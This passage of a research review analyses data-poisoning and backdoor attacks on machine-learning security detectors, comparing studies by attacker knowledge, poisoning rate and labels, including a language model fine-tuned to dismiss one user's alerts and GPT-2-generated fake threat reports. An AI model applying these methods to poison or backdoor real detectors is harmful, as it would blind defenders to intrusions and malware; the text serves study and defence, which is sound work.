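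The generator was a Bayesian network, which breaks a complicated distribution into simpler ones:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Each x is a field in the log, such as the port or the number of bytes, and its "parents" are the fields it directly depends on. For example, the service depends on the port, and the number of bytes depends on the number of packets. A model that sampled each field independently might pair a mail service with a web port. Severi and colleagues combined statistics from the attacker's data with their own knowledge of networks to decide which fields depend on which, then learned the probabilities from the same data.

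The experiments compared the generated triggers with full triggers, copied from real malicious traffic, and trimmed triggers, which left out unnecessary connections. At poisoning rates of 0.5% or more, all three succeeded more than 80% of the time against a detector built from decision trees. Against a neural network, the generated triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, the full ones about 70%, and the trimmed ones about 40%. The generated triggers were also the smallest, so the attacker could send fewer connections without losing effectiveness.

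In the logs, the generated triggers were the least conspicuous of the three types, measured by how much the poisoned data differed from clean data in each field. All three differed from clean data less than two clean sets of benign traffic differed from each other. But in the features, a standard anomaly detector did slightly better against the generated triggers than against the full ones in one set of tests, scoring 0.078 instead of 0.056 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both scores are so low that the detector was close to useless, but the generated triggers were no harder to detect there than copied traffic.

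Some generated connections might also be impossible to send. TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, requires machines to exchange packets in a set order, and a model that fills in log fields can generate a record that violates that order. Severi and colleagues expected better generators to solve this soon. Three years later, Liu, Tayeen and colleagues still list realistic traffic generation as an open problem in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026). They warn that synthetic traffic can match real traffic statistically while getting protocols, timing or network layout wrong.

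There has been some progress on defence. *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (Severi, 2024) tests a training-data cleaning method against both generated and full triggers.

### Fake threat reports

Text is easier to fake than network traffic because it only has to be readable. Security teams share reports of new threats, known as threat intelligence, and some defensive systems automatically collect these reports from public sources. The systems may train on the reports or use them to fill a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts such as which malware exploits which flaw.

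*Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) describes false reports made with GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI had released. Its successor, GPT-3, was then available only through a paid service, so GPT-2 gave the researchers more control. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 articles from the blog Krebs on Security, 16,000 public records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. When given the opening words of a real report, the model wrote a different ending. For example, a real notice warned that anyone could upload files to a site through a WordPress plugin. The fake named another version of the plugin and another flaw, so a reader who trusted it could have fixed the wrong thing. Another fake placed the hacking group APT41 in Moscow, though researchers generally link it to China.

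Professional threat hunters, whose job is to look for signs of intruders, labelled nearly all the fakes as true. Ranade and colleagues describe them as equally likely to believe fake and real reports. If the hunters accepted nearly all the real reports too, the result may reflect their habit of trusting well-written text as much as the quality of the fakes. Someone who has to judge a short passage without looking up its source can rely on little besides the writing. At work, a hunter could check the vulnerability record, but an automated system that takes in everything a source publishes may not check it.

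The researchers kept the fake reports on their own machines and tested them on a knowledge graph and a collection of security texts, not on a malware classifier or an intrusion detector. As with the document store that Apurba and colleagues studied, the attack is data poisoning in the strict sense only when a model trains on the reports.

Open-weight language models much better than GPT-2 are now available, so fake text can probably be more convincing today than the 2021 fakes were. But an attacker still has to get the text into a source that the defender's system reads.

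### When the generator belongs to the defender

Defenders use generators because good training data for intrusion detectors is scarce. Liu and colleagues describe the available datasets as small, outdated and incomplete, with few examples of rare attacks, and real traffic is often too sensitive to share. A generator can fill gaps in the records, produce more examples of a rare attack, or create synthetic traffic that is safer to share.

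It also gives an attacker a less direct route to the detector. The poison first changes the generator's parameters, the generator then produces synthetic samples, and the detector learns from those. In the notation of the two-level problem, with u for the generator's parameters and Y for its synthetic samples:

u(P) = the value of u that minimises the generator's loss on D ∪ P

w(P) = the value of w that minimises L(φ(D′ ∪ Y), w), where a generator with parameters u(P) produced Y

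D′ is any real data the detector also learns from. The attack is harder to plan because the attacker now has to predict two rounds of training.

On the other hand, a generator can increase the number of poisoned records. Suppose a company has 950 records of normal traffic and 50 of a rare attack, and that 10 of those 50 are decoys like the ones used against Polygraph. The poisoning rate is 1%. To balance the two classes, the company generates another 900 records of the rare attack. If the generator reproduces its training data faithfully, about 180 of these will resemble the decoys. The detector then learns from 1,900 records, of which about 190, or 10%, are misleading, even though the attacker supplied only 10.

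*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) studies how well a generator reproduces what an attacker puts into its training data. The attacker knows the training data and can change it, but doesn't know the generator's design or how its owner trains it. The attacker tries to change how often two features occur together without changing how often each occurs overall.

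For two features that are either present or absent, there are four combinations. Let a be the share of samples with neither feature, b and c the shares with only one of them, and d the share with both. The attack changes these shares by an amount ε:

a → a + ε, b → b − ε, c → c − ε, d → d + ε

The totals for each feature stay the same because the changes to the combinations cancel out. A positive ε makes the features occur together more often, and a negative ε less often.

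Here is how this might look in security data, taking "malicious" as one feature and "uses a rare port" as the other:

| Records out of 1,000 | Before | After, with ε = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rare port | 300 | 200 |
| Malicious, common port | 200 | 300 |
| Benign, rare port | 100 | 200 |
| Benign, common port | 400 | 300 |

After the attack, there are still 500 malicious records and 400 records that use a rare port, so a defender who checks each column separately sees no change. But before the attack, 75% of the records using a rare port were malicious, which made rare ports a useful warning sign. Now only 50% are, the same as for all traffic, so a detector trained on faithful synthetic copies of the altered data would learn to ignore the port.

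The attacker in this example replaces 200 records, but many real attackers can only add data. To remove the association by adding records, while keeping the proportions of malicious records and of rare ports the same, they would have to add 500 records to the original 1,000. A defender might notice the increase by counting the records.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on two image generators, using photographs of faces and of food. In real faces, an open mouth and lipstick were barely associated. Poisoning one generator raised the association in the faces it produced from 0.13 to 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association. Poisoning the other raised it from 0.02 to 0.20. Image quality and the frequency of each feature hardly changed.

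However, the generators weakened the poison. In the paper's most extreme version, the attacker replaces 58% of the face data to link high cheekbones with being male. Based on the shares given, this would raise the association in the training data from about −0.25 to 0.94. In the faces that the two poisoned generators produced, it was only 0.44 and 0.16. Mohus and colleagues suggest that this is because generators copy their training data only approximately and because the software that labelled the generated faces made mistakes. The faithful copying in the examples above is therefore closer to a worst case than to what a defender should expect.

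The attack also needed a lot of data. In the experiment that varied the attacker's share of the training set, the effect became statistically clear only above 10%, a far larger share than the backdoors on network flows required. Other attacks on generators may need less. The same paper cites work by Souly and colleagues suggesting that roughly 250 documents can be enough to manipulate a language model, whatever the size of its training set. That figure is a count rather than a share, so it isn't directly comparable with the 10%. A company that trains a generator on a few thousand flows has too little data for the size of its training set to protect it.

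Nobody trained a detector on the poisoned output, and the tests included no tables or network traffic. The idea could carry over, since a table of network flows has columns whose associations matter. A table would also be easier to check. The number of feature pairs grows only with the square of the number of features, so EMBER's 2,351 features make about 2.8 million pairs. A computer can easily count these, although Mohus and colleagues argue that checking every pair takes too much computation. It's harder to know which associations should be there, because malware and benign software differ in thousands of ways.

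### Generator access and detector access together

A table can combine the generator levels with the detector levels. It is meant to organize the literature, not to rank danger.

| | White-box detector | Grey-box detector | Black-box detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box generator | pGAN, by Muñoz-González and colleagues, on images | Severi and colleagues, on network flows | Ranade and colleagues, on threat reports |
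| Grey-box generator | Empty | Empty | Mohus and colleagues, on a defender's image generator, with no detector |
| Black-box generator | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Two of these placements are debatable. Ranade and colleagues attacked a knowledge graph, which is only loosely a detector, though their attacker needed to know little more than which public sources the graph draws on. Mohus and colleagues had no detector. Their attack fits the black-box column because it uses no information about one, but to do harm, an attacker would need some knowledge of the detector to choose features that matter to it.

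The four works leave five cells empty, including the whole bottom row. This probably reflects how researchers work more than what attackers can do. A researcher who controls the generator can repeat the experiment and explain the result, which is difficult with a hosted model that may change from month to month. Yet the bottom-right cell describes one of the easiest attackers to imagine, someone who prompts a hosted language model for false threat reports and posts them where an automated collector might find them. The main difference from the attacker in the 2021 study is that the provider could refuse or record the request.

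The table also doesn't show who owns the generator. All the attacks in the top row use the attacker's own generator. A separate table for defenders' generators would have eight of its nine cells empty. One of those empty cells deserves attention because it covers an attacker who knows both the generator's training data and the detector's features. If several organisations pool their data to train a generator, each participant might know both.

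### Is access to the generator cheap?

Attackers can always choose a generator that they fully control, but they lack access to the detector. This is a reason to leave the generator out of the threat model, and the published attacks mostly support doing so. The pGAN and network-flow attacks used generators that the researchers built themselves, and Ranade and colleagues used a model that anyone could download. None of these attacks required breaking into a system to get the generator.

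An attacker also needs data to train the generator. Public text was enough for the false threat reports, but the Bayesian network learned from traffic captured on the same university network as the victim's, which an outsider might struggle to get. pGAN needs a copy of the victim's classifier, or a surrogate close enough for the poison to transfer. So white-box access to a generator may be easy to get, but a generator that is useful against a particular detector can be almost as hard to get as access to the detector itself.

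The argument fails when the generator belongs to the defender. The attacker can't replace it with a more convenient one, and its weights and training data may be as well protected as the detector's. The exceptions are when the defender trains the generator on a public dataset, as Mohus and colleagues assume, or downloads one that somebody else has trained. A downloaded generator could already be corrupted, so the attacker may not need to poison anything at the company.

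An attacker could benefit from access to the defender's generator even without being able to change it. The generator has learned the distribution of the company's data, so an attacker who can draw samples from it gets something like the detector's training data. That could turn black-box access to the detector into grey-box access. In the FAIL experiments on Drebin, an attacker who knew the features did almost as well with similar apps as with the real training data. Samples from a good generator might work about as well as similar apps, although the experiments didn't use a generator. A company that publishes synthetic data to protect its customers' privacy should therefore consider what an attacker could learn about its detector from that data.

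### Can a better generator make up for not knowing the features?

Not knowing the detector's features was the attacker's biggest handicap in the FAIL experiments, and a better generator could remove part of that handicap. If generated samples followed exactly the same distribution as real ones, their features would also follow the same distribution as real features, whatever feature mapping φ the detector used. The attacker could then hide the poison without knowing which features the detector uses.

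Real generators fall short of this. In the network-flow study, for example, the generated triggers may have had plausible values in each field but implausible combinations of values. They looked the most natural when compared with clean data one log field at a time, but they didn't look more natural to the anomaly detector, which used sums and counts over many connections.

Poison also has to change the detector as well as escape notice. Poison that matches clean data perfectly and has the correct labels is more clean data. In the worked example, a perfect generator of normal traffic would produce values that average 10, and adding a thousand of them would leave the detector's limit at 25. To move the limit, the attacker has to send more megabytes than normal, which means knowing or guessing that the detector measures megabytes. An attacker who guessed that it counted connections might send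 many small ones and leave the limit unchanged. Changing every feature at once would be more likely to include the right one, but the traffic would look less normal.

None of the four works tested this directly by hiding the features from the attacker and then improving the generator. In the closest experiment, Severi and colleagues replaced the detector's sums and counts with features learned by a neural network. The attack then succeeded only 7% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 63% at a rate of 10%. The new detector also grouped connections differently, so the features may not account for the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that hard-to-target features can make an attack much less successful, even when the attacker has similar traffic to learn from.

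A better generator should help most where the detector learns directly from raw content. Unlike Drebin's classifier, which may use a secret list of features, a language model that reads threat reports takes in the text itself, so any such model will see a false statement in a report it reads. That may be why the only attack in the table to test a black-box target used text. A better generator should help least with features that don't come from the sample. For example, a file's reputation score may depend on how long the file has been in circulation and how many machines have run it, neither of which a generator can control, even if it writes every byte of the file.

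## How much damage did poisoning do in experiments at each level?

In the FAIL experiments, attackers who knew less about a detector usually did less damage to it. Later results are harder to compare because the attackers had different goals. One attacker with full knowledge of a detector needed to poison a fifth of the training data to make it useless. Another, who knew nothing about the eight detectors under attack, poisoned less than 4% and got most of 60 chosen files misclassified. Both results also depended on how the poisoned samples got their labels.

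### Full knowledge of a network-scan detector

In *Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models*, Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues (2021) tried to make an intrusion detector wrong as often as possible. Their white-box attacker placed each poisoned sample close to a real training point but gave it the wrong label. The detector's accuracy fell from 95% to less than 50%.

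*A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr, 2024) describes the conditions of the experiment. The detector looked for network scans, in which an intruder probes machines to find out what runs on them, and the traffic was synthetic. Poison made up 20% of the data. To reach that rate, an attacker would have to add 25,000 mislabelled records to 100,000 clean ones, and a company that tested the retrained detector on a few trusted samples would notice the damage at once.

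Attacks meant to cause general damage often use high poisoning rates, such as pGAN's 40%. Saini and colleagues also describe work by Paudice and colleagues in which flipping 20% of the labels made a classifier's error up to six times higher.

Venkatesan and colleagues also tested a defence that trained ten classifiers on different subsets of the data and used disagreement between them to find and remove suspicious samples. The ensemble remained robust even when 30% of the training data was poisoned. *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies* (Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2022) extended the attack and the defence to other types of classifier and reported that the cleaning reduced performance very little. The same group designed both the attack and the defence, so the defence may not withstand 30% poisoning by an attacker who plans around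 the cleaning.

### One network flow in 100,000

*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports backdoors at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or ten flows in a training set of a million. The detector was a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset that describes network flows with more than 80 features.

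The threat model assumes "limited control over the training data and no direct access to model internals", so the low rate does not imply an attacker with full knowledge. The attacker does know the features, because the experiments changed chosen feature values directly. This makes the attacker grey-box, with the unusual ability to work in the feature space.

The threat model doesn't mention labels. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), which also studies backdoors in intrusion detectors, explicitly requires the attacker to both insert the trigger and flip the label. The attacker could, for example, upload a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site and wait for the victim to train on it. This method would also suit the attack by Spelter and colleagues, since anyone who publishes an altered copy of a dataset can set both its features and its labels.

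The backdoor did not work reliably at 0.001% in every experiment. These are the results for brute-force attacks, in which an intruder tries one password after another, before and after the researchers tried to repair the detector:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

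The damage depended heavily on which feature carried the trigger. Features that measure the time between packets achieved nearly the maximum success rate at very low poisoning rates, averaged over four kinds of attack. Features that count packets per second needed far more poison when used alone, but two of them together averaged close to 100% success even at the lowest poisoning rates tested. Accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97% when the researchers poisoned a pair of timing features.

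Timing features would be hard to control on a real network. The gaps between packets sent in one direction usually add up to nearly the whole duration of the flow, so an attacker who lengthens the gaps also lengthens the flow. Changing only one of these values may produce a record that no real flow could have. The gaps between reply packets also depend on the machine at the other end. The result is therefore better evidence of the danger of downloading a poisoned dataset than of the danger from an intruder who can only send traffic. In the 2023 network-flow study, where the attacker could only add connections, the lowest effective rate was 0.1%, a hundred times higher.

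To find the poisoned feature, Spelter and colleagues changed one feature at a time and measured how easily each change made attack traffic look benign. This alone was not enough, because clean detectors are also very sensitive to some features. In one poisoned detector, the trigger feature ranked only 21st. They therefore compared the detector with a second one trained on a small set of trusted data to imitate normal behaviour. The poisoned feature then ranked first in two of the three reported cases and second in the other, which is good but not the "unambiguous" separation they claim.

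The researchers repaired the detector by removing the neurons that responded most to the trigger, then training it a little further on clean data. This nearly eliminated the backdoor except at a poisoning rate of 0.005%, the lowest rate in the table at which the backdoor always worked before the repair. A quarter of the attacks still succeeded at that rate, and the researchers don't explain why. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's poisoning rate can't rule out that the repair will leave a similar share of attacks working.

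### Poisoning a feed of new malware

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) modified real Windows programs instead of feature values. Their defender keeps collecting files and retraining a malware classifier built from decision trees. The attacker knows roughly which features the classifier uses and has public data, but cannot see the classifier or its private training set. The attacker adds harmless material to malware in a way that lets it still run, then sends the modified files into the feed the defender collects from.

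The most damaging poison made up 2.85% of the training data. It lowered recall, the share of malware the classifier catches, from 94.7% to 86.0%. The classifier went from missing about one malicious file in 19 to about one in seven.

The poison barely changed another measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which fell from 0.9922 to 0.9918. The classifier gives each file a score and flags those that score above a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of malware caught against the share of benign files wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

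The classifier could still tell malware from benign files almost as well as before, but it was less likely to flag files of either kind. The threshold had risen from 0.60 to 0.79, and the share of benign files wrongly flagged had dropped from 3.2% to 0.9%.

The way the defender sets the threshold probably explains this. Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Suppose a company has 1,000 files labelled benign and chooses a threshold that only five of them exceed. An attacker adds 30 malicious files labelled benign, and the classifier correctly scores 20 of them above the threshold. The company sees 25 apparent false alarms and raises the threshold until only about five files remain above it. Real malware with scores between the old threshold and the new one now gets through.

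If this explanation is right, a company could undo much of the damage without retraining by using a small set of trusted files to reset the threshold. Dolejš and colleagues didn't test this. The area under the curve also covers thresholds that no company would use, so it might not reflect a loss at the low false-positive rates that matter in practice. Comparing the recall of the clean and poisoned classifiers at the same false-positive rate would show whether the explanation is right, but the researchers don't report it.

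The damage depended on wrong labels. When the modified malware entered the training data correctly labelled as malicious, performance stayed stable. The attacker therefore needs someone else's labelling system to mislabel the files, but the most damaging files were unlikely to cause this. Their light modifications changed the verdict of the attacker's own surrogate on 2.9% of the malware it had previously detected. The heaviest modifications changed the verdict on 50.8%, but the poison made from those files did less harm, with recall staying at about 93% even at a poisoning rate of 6.73%.

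The surrogate passed 32.6% of the lightly modified files, but the figures imply that it would have passed about 30% of them unmodified. The poisoning rates rise with the share of files that the surrogate passed, which suggests that the researchers inserted only those files. If so, the most damaging poison was mostly malware that a weak detector would miss anyway, and the modifications added very little.

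Dolejš and colleagues also built a filter of three classifiers, which examine a file's bytes, its text and library names, and its structure. A new file enters the training data only if all three agree on it. The paper's headline catch rate, 95.6% of the poison, is for the heaviest modifications. The researchers give no catch rate for the light ones that did the most damage. The structural classifier caught 94.2% alone, and light modifications leave fewer structural changes for it to detect.

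The filter also kept only 84.5% of clean data, so out of 100,000 clean files, it would reject 15,500 or leave them for manual review. The researchers call their evaluation preliminary. It used 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, whereas a real pipeline retrains repeatedly.

### A second detector that looks for unusual files

Some companies use a drift detector alongside the malware classifier. It flags files that differ from the training data, because the classifier is more likely to be wrong about them. Analysts can then inspect the most unusual files and add them to the next training set. An attacker has to get malware past both systems.

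Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked this combination on Windows and Android files. The attacker knew the features and had 10% of the initial training data. Analysts labeled every new training file correctly, so the attacker had to plant a clean-label backdoor. On Windows, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features, the same limit Severi and colleagues used on EMBER.

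Against the classifier alone, the backdoor looks devastating. With as few as 100 poisoned Windows files, or about 0.3% of the training data after balancing, up to 100% of the triggered malware passed. But the researchers also added the same trigger to malware without poisoning anything, and much of that malware passed too. With a surrogate of the same type as the victim's classifier, the results were:

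| Files and size of the trigger | Success without poisoning | Success with poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, smallest trigger | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Windows, largest trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning raised the attack's success rate when the trigger was small but barely changed it when the trigger was large. With one of the other surrogates, poisoning even seems to have lowered success with the largest Windows trigger, from 95.6% to 91.3%. Measuring the effect of poisoning therefore requires comparing a backdoor's success rate with that of the same trigger on a clean detector, since some of the success may come from plain evasion.

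More poison could also make the whole attack less successful. One of the drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file's features into a short code and reconstructs them from it. CADE treats a file as unusual if its code is far from what is typical of either class. To reconstruct many poisoned files accurately, the autoencoder has to give them different codes, and room near the centre of the benign class is limited. In one test with a small autoencoder, the average distance between triggered malware and that centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned Windows files rose from 100 to 1,000. Malware that fooled the classifier was then more likely to be sent to an analyst. With a larger autoencoder, the distance didn't increase for the Windows files, but it did for the Android ones.

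The poisoned files also have to look unusual enough for the company to select them for retraining, but malware that later carries the same trigger has to look ordinary enough for the drift detector to ignore it.

To isolate the effect of poisoning, Yang, Lie and Papernot assume that every file the company adds when it retrains is poison. A real company would also add unusual files from other people. Some of the attacker's files would then not be selected, and the other people's files could change what both systems learn.

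### Attacking the labels without knowing the detector

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bi-Iocane, an attack that challenges the assumption that antivirus labels make it hard to poison a detector with mislabelled files. The attacker knows nothing about the victim detector's design, features or training data, but can submit files to the antivirus engines and see the verdicts.

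Antivirus engines often look for specific byte patterns, so a tiny change to a file can flip the label they give it. A detector trained on data usually uses the file as a whole, so the same change barely affects its output. The attacker can therefore make near-copies of a chosen file that the engines mislabel. If enough of these copies enter the training data, the detector learns to mislabel the original file too. The attack has no trigger because the attacker never has to modify the original.

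The attacker may want the detector to pass a piece of malware, or to flag somebody else's harmless program, which the researchers call defamation.

One experiment tested a poisoning attack on eight detectors that use six kinds of feature, with 241,070 Windows files. Thirteen antivirus engines supplied the labels, and a file counted as benign only if all 13 agreed. The targets were 30 malicious and 30 benign programs. On average, the poisoned detectors misclassified 92.08% of these targets, while the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on clean files hardly changed.

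The 92.08% result comes from detectors poisoned for all 60 targets at once, at a total poisoning rate of 3.711%. The 0.06% rate given in the paper is per target. At the lowest total rate tested, 0.220%, average success was 56.25%.

A rate of 0.06% can still be enough for an attacker with a single target. In separate tests, the researchers tried to make eight detectors accept a copy of the WannaCry ransomware and flag Kaspersky's scanning program. About 100 poisoned files per target fooled all eight. Five per target were enough to fool four detectors about WannaCry and six detectors about the Kaspersky program.

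Adding more poison did not always make the attack more effective. One detector that reads raw bytes misclassified 96.67% of the 60 targets at a total poisoning rate of 0.955%, but only 70% at nearly twice that rate. The researchers don't explain the drop. It may be due to chance variation in training, in which case small differences between these figures may also be due to chance.

All the success rates apply only if the victim collects the attacker's files together with their wrong labels. A company might never download them, or might discard near-duplicates or rescan old files before training. Yang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and did not test the attack on a real company's pipeline.

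The researchers checked the labels on VirusTotal, which uses more than 70 engines. The average number of engines that flagged the 30 modified benign files rose from 0 to 25.90. People who build training sets commonly treat a file as malicious once about ten engines flag it, so these files would probably get the wrong label. For the 30 modified malicious files, the average fell from 52.40 to 29.43, which is still well above the usual limit. A file generally gets a benign label only if few or no engines flag it. VirusTotal's labels therefore look open to defamation, in which benign files are labelled malicious, but the researchers got malware labelled benign only with their own group of 13 engines.

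Six existing defences only reduced the attack's average success rate from 92.08% to between 82.14% and 86.67%. Five of them remove the most suspicious samples, set here at 5% of each class. That is more than the total amount of poison, so a perfect filter could have removed all of it. They failed because they are designed to find poisoned samples that look odd or share a trigger, and these samples were near-copies of ordinary files. The largest reduction was on a detector that turns files into images, where a filter based on training loss cut the success rate from 100% to 55%.

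The sixth defence divided the training data into five parts, trained a model on each and took a majority vote of their predictions. With about 100 poisoned files per target, each part would contain around 20, so the proportion of poisoned files would stay roughly the same. Voting helps only if most of the models are trained on data without poison, so five parts were probably far too few. The researchers suggest limiting the number of very similar files in the training set, which would address the attack more directly, but they did not test this.

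### Supplying the detector instead of poisoning it

An attacker doesn't need to find out how a victim's detector works if the victim can be persuaded to use one the attacker supplies. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a scenario in which a security team uses a language model to sort alerts and switches to a fine-tuned version because it has a better benchmark score. The attacker who published that version has trained it to dismiss every alert about one user, Alice.

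This attacker is white-box under the classification in *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. The poisoning rate means little here because an attacker who trains the model can use as much poison as they like. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually study rates of 5% or lower because an outsider has to hide the poison from whoever trains the model. Karlsen and Eilertsen used 100 mislabelled alerts in a set of 1,100, or about 9%.

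Researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, on poisoned data. Both models then dismissed all of Alice's malicious alerts in the test. When fine-tuned on clean data, Llama dismissed 20% of them and Qwen dismissed 71%, so poisoning added only 29 percentage points to Qwen's error rate.

The poisoned models scored 82.7% on ordinary alerts, up from about 18% before fine-tuning, and the researchers describe them as high-performing for that reason. A program that called every alert benign would score about 85%, because 850 of the 1,000 ordinary alerts were benign. The clean fine-tuned models scored 96% and 86%.

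The poisoned models may have been dismissing every alert as benign. Both scored exactly 82.7%, and the untuned Qwen model scored 17.3%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the poisoned models did this and the untuned model called every alert malicious. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models dismissed malicious alerts about other users, which would show whether they had learned anything about Alice in particular. A model that dismisses everything is still dangerous, but a team would catch it by testing it on a few known attacks. The alerts were also synthetic and much simpler than real ones.

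### Does less knowledge mean less damage?

| Study and data | What the attacker knows | Labels on the poison | Poisoning rate | Result | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesan and colleagues, synthetic network scans | Everything | Wrong | 20% | Accuracy fell from 95% to under 50% | Adding a very large number of mislabelled records |
| Karlsen and Eilertsen, synthetic alerts | Everything, having trained the model | Wrong | 9% | Dismissed 100% of one user's malicious alerts | The victim adopts the attacker's model |
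| Spelter and colleagues, public network-flow dataset | The features, but not the model's internals | Not stated | 0.001% to 0.005% | 28% to 100% success for brute-force attacks | Setting feature values directly |
| Dolejš and colleagues, Windows programs | Similar features and public data | Wrong | 2.85% | Recall fell from 94.7% to 86.0% | Somebody else mislabels the malware |
| Yang, Lie and Papernot, Windows and Android files | The features and a tenth of the initial training data | Correct | About 0.3% to 5% | Up to 100% success against the classifier, but sometimes less against both systems with more poison | Every file added at retraining is poison |
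| Yang, Wang and colleagues, Windows programs | Nothing about the detector, but can query the antivirus engines | Wrong | 3.711% in total | 92.08% of chosen files misclassified | The victim collects the files and their labels |

Knowing less can't help an attacker who chooses well, though someone who read only the columns for knowledge and poisoning rate might conclude that it does. An attacker with full knowledge could ignore it and carry out Bi-Iocane, provided they could also query the engines and submit files, so their best available attack is at least as damaging as that of an outsider with the same capabilities. The experiments measure particular attacks, and an attack designed to use a lot of knowledge may be worse for a given purpose than one designed to do without it.

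The attacker's goal explains part of the pattern. Making a detector useless requires changing its output on most inputs, which took far more poisoned data than changing it only for a few targets or for inputs with a trigger.

Labels account for much of the remaining difference in damage. In the FAIL experiments, which used a clean-label attack, not knowing the features was the attacker's biggest handicap. Bi-Iocane avoids this handicap because a near-copy of a file resembles the original whichever features the detector uses, and the wrong label then causes the damage. Dolejš and colleagues found that the same poisoned files did harm only when their labels were wrong, which is the clearest evidence in the table that labels can matter more than knowledge of the detector.

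The attacker's knowledge still affected the damage within some studies, though not always in the expected direction. On Windows files, a surrogate of the same type as the victim's classifier let up to 100% of the triggered malware pass, while the small autoencoder reached 91.3%. But against one drift detector on Android files, surrogates that imitated the drift detector were much less effective than the one that imitated the classifier. They pushed the poisoned files towards the centre of the benign class, where the autoencoder already had little space left.

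Full access to one model helped very little against a different one. Dolejš and colleagues first tried preparing their malware with full access to a model that reads raw bytes, but only 0.3% of the files got past the surrogate, which used other features. Trial and error without access to any model's internals got up to 50.8% past it.

In 2018, Suciu and colleagues kept the detector, data, labels and goal the same while taking away the attacker's knowledge piece by piece. None of the six studies did the same, so Suciu and colleagues' conclusion that hidden features protect a detector still stands for clean-label attacks on malware classifiers. No comparable experiment has tested it against attackers who can cause wrong labels, and Bi-Iocane suggests that hiding the features would protect a detector much less against them.

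## What can an attacker learn about a detector from open sources?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided what the attacker knew. A real outsider has to find it out, and some of it is public. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information about a target that anyone can gather from public sources, such as research papers, product manuals, job advertisements and published code. The term is unrelated to open-source software.

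Security researchers call the information-gathering stage of an attack reconnaissance. In passive reconnaissance, the attacker reads what is public and sends nothing to the victim's systems. In active reconnaissance, the attacker probes those systems and studies how they respond, for instance by scanning a network or submitting files to a detector.

Active probing can reveal how a detector behaves today, which a two-year-old paper can't. But probing is easier to notice, since a company usually can't tell that somebody has read its papers. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that every test of a network intrusion detector makes the attacker create more strange traffic. Spreading the tests over days or weeks makes a sudden alarm less likely, but the attack becomes more expensive and the defenders have longer to spot it.

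### Reconnaissance in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts such catalogues into those that record weaknesses, incidents or attackers' behaviour, and places ATLAS in the last group. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Both are organised by tactics, which are attackers' goals, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them.

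Reconnaissance is one of the tactics. In ATT&CK, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, it covers details of the victim's organisation, infrastructure and staff. The July 2026 release of ATLAS, by MITRE (2026), mentions the victim's AI capabilities and research efforts instead. These are the techniques most relevant to a malware detector:

| Technique | What the attacker studies | Evidence label |
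|---|---|---|
| Search Open Technical Databases | Papers, preprints and technical blogs | Demonstrated |
| Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Published attacks on the same kind of model | Demonstrated |
| Search Victim-Owned Websites | Product details, staff and business relationships | Demonstrated |
| Search Application Repositories | App stores, for products with AI components | Demonstrated |
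| Active Scanning | The victim's own systems, through direct contact | Realized |

The labels indicate the level of evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the lowest label, Feasible, as work shown in a research or academic setting. The next label is Demonstrated, and the highest is Realized. Active Scanning is the only technique in the table labeled Realized. Scanning leaves traces that investigators can find, so real cases of it are probably easier to record than cases of reading open sources, and the label doesn't show that attackers prefer scanning.

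Some cases fall between passive and active. MITRE notes that a company hosting its own public dataset may see who downloads it, and that some owners require registration or a written request. An attacker who submits a file to a public antivirus service is actively probing, and the service sees the file, but the company whose detector the attacker is targeting may never learn of the submission.

ATLAS lists collecting public datasets and models as a separate technique. An attacker can use them to train a "proxy", ATLAS's term for a surrogate model. MITRE describes this as a way to develop attacks that need more access than the attacker has. Open-source research can therefore turn a black-box attacker into a grey-box one without any contact with the detector.

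### What one vendor gives away

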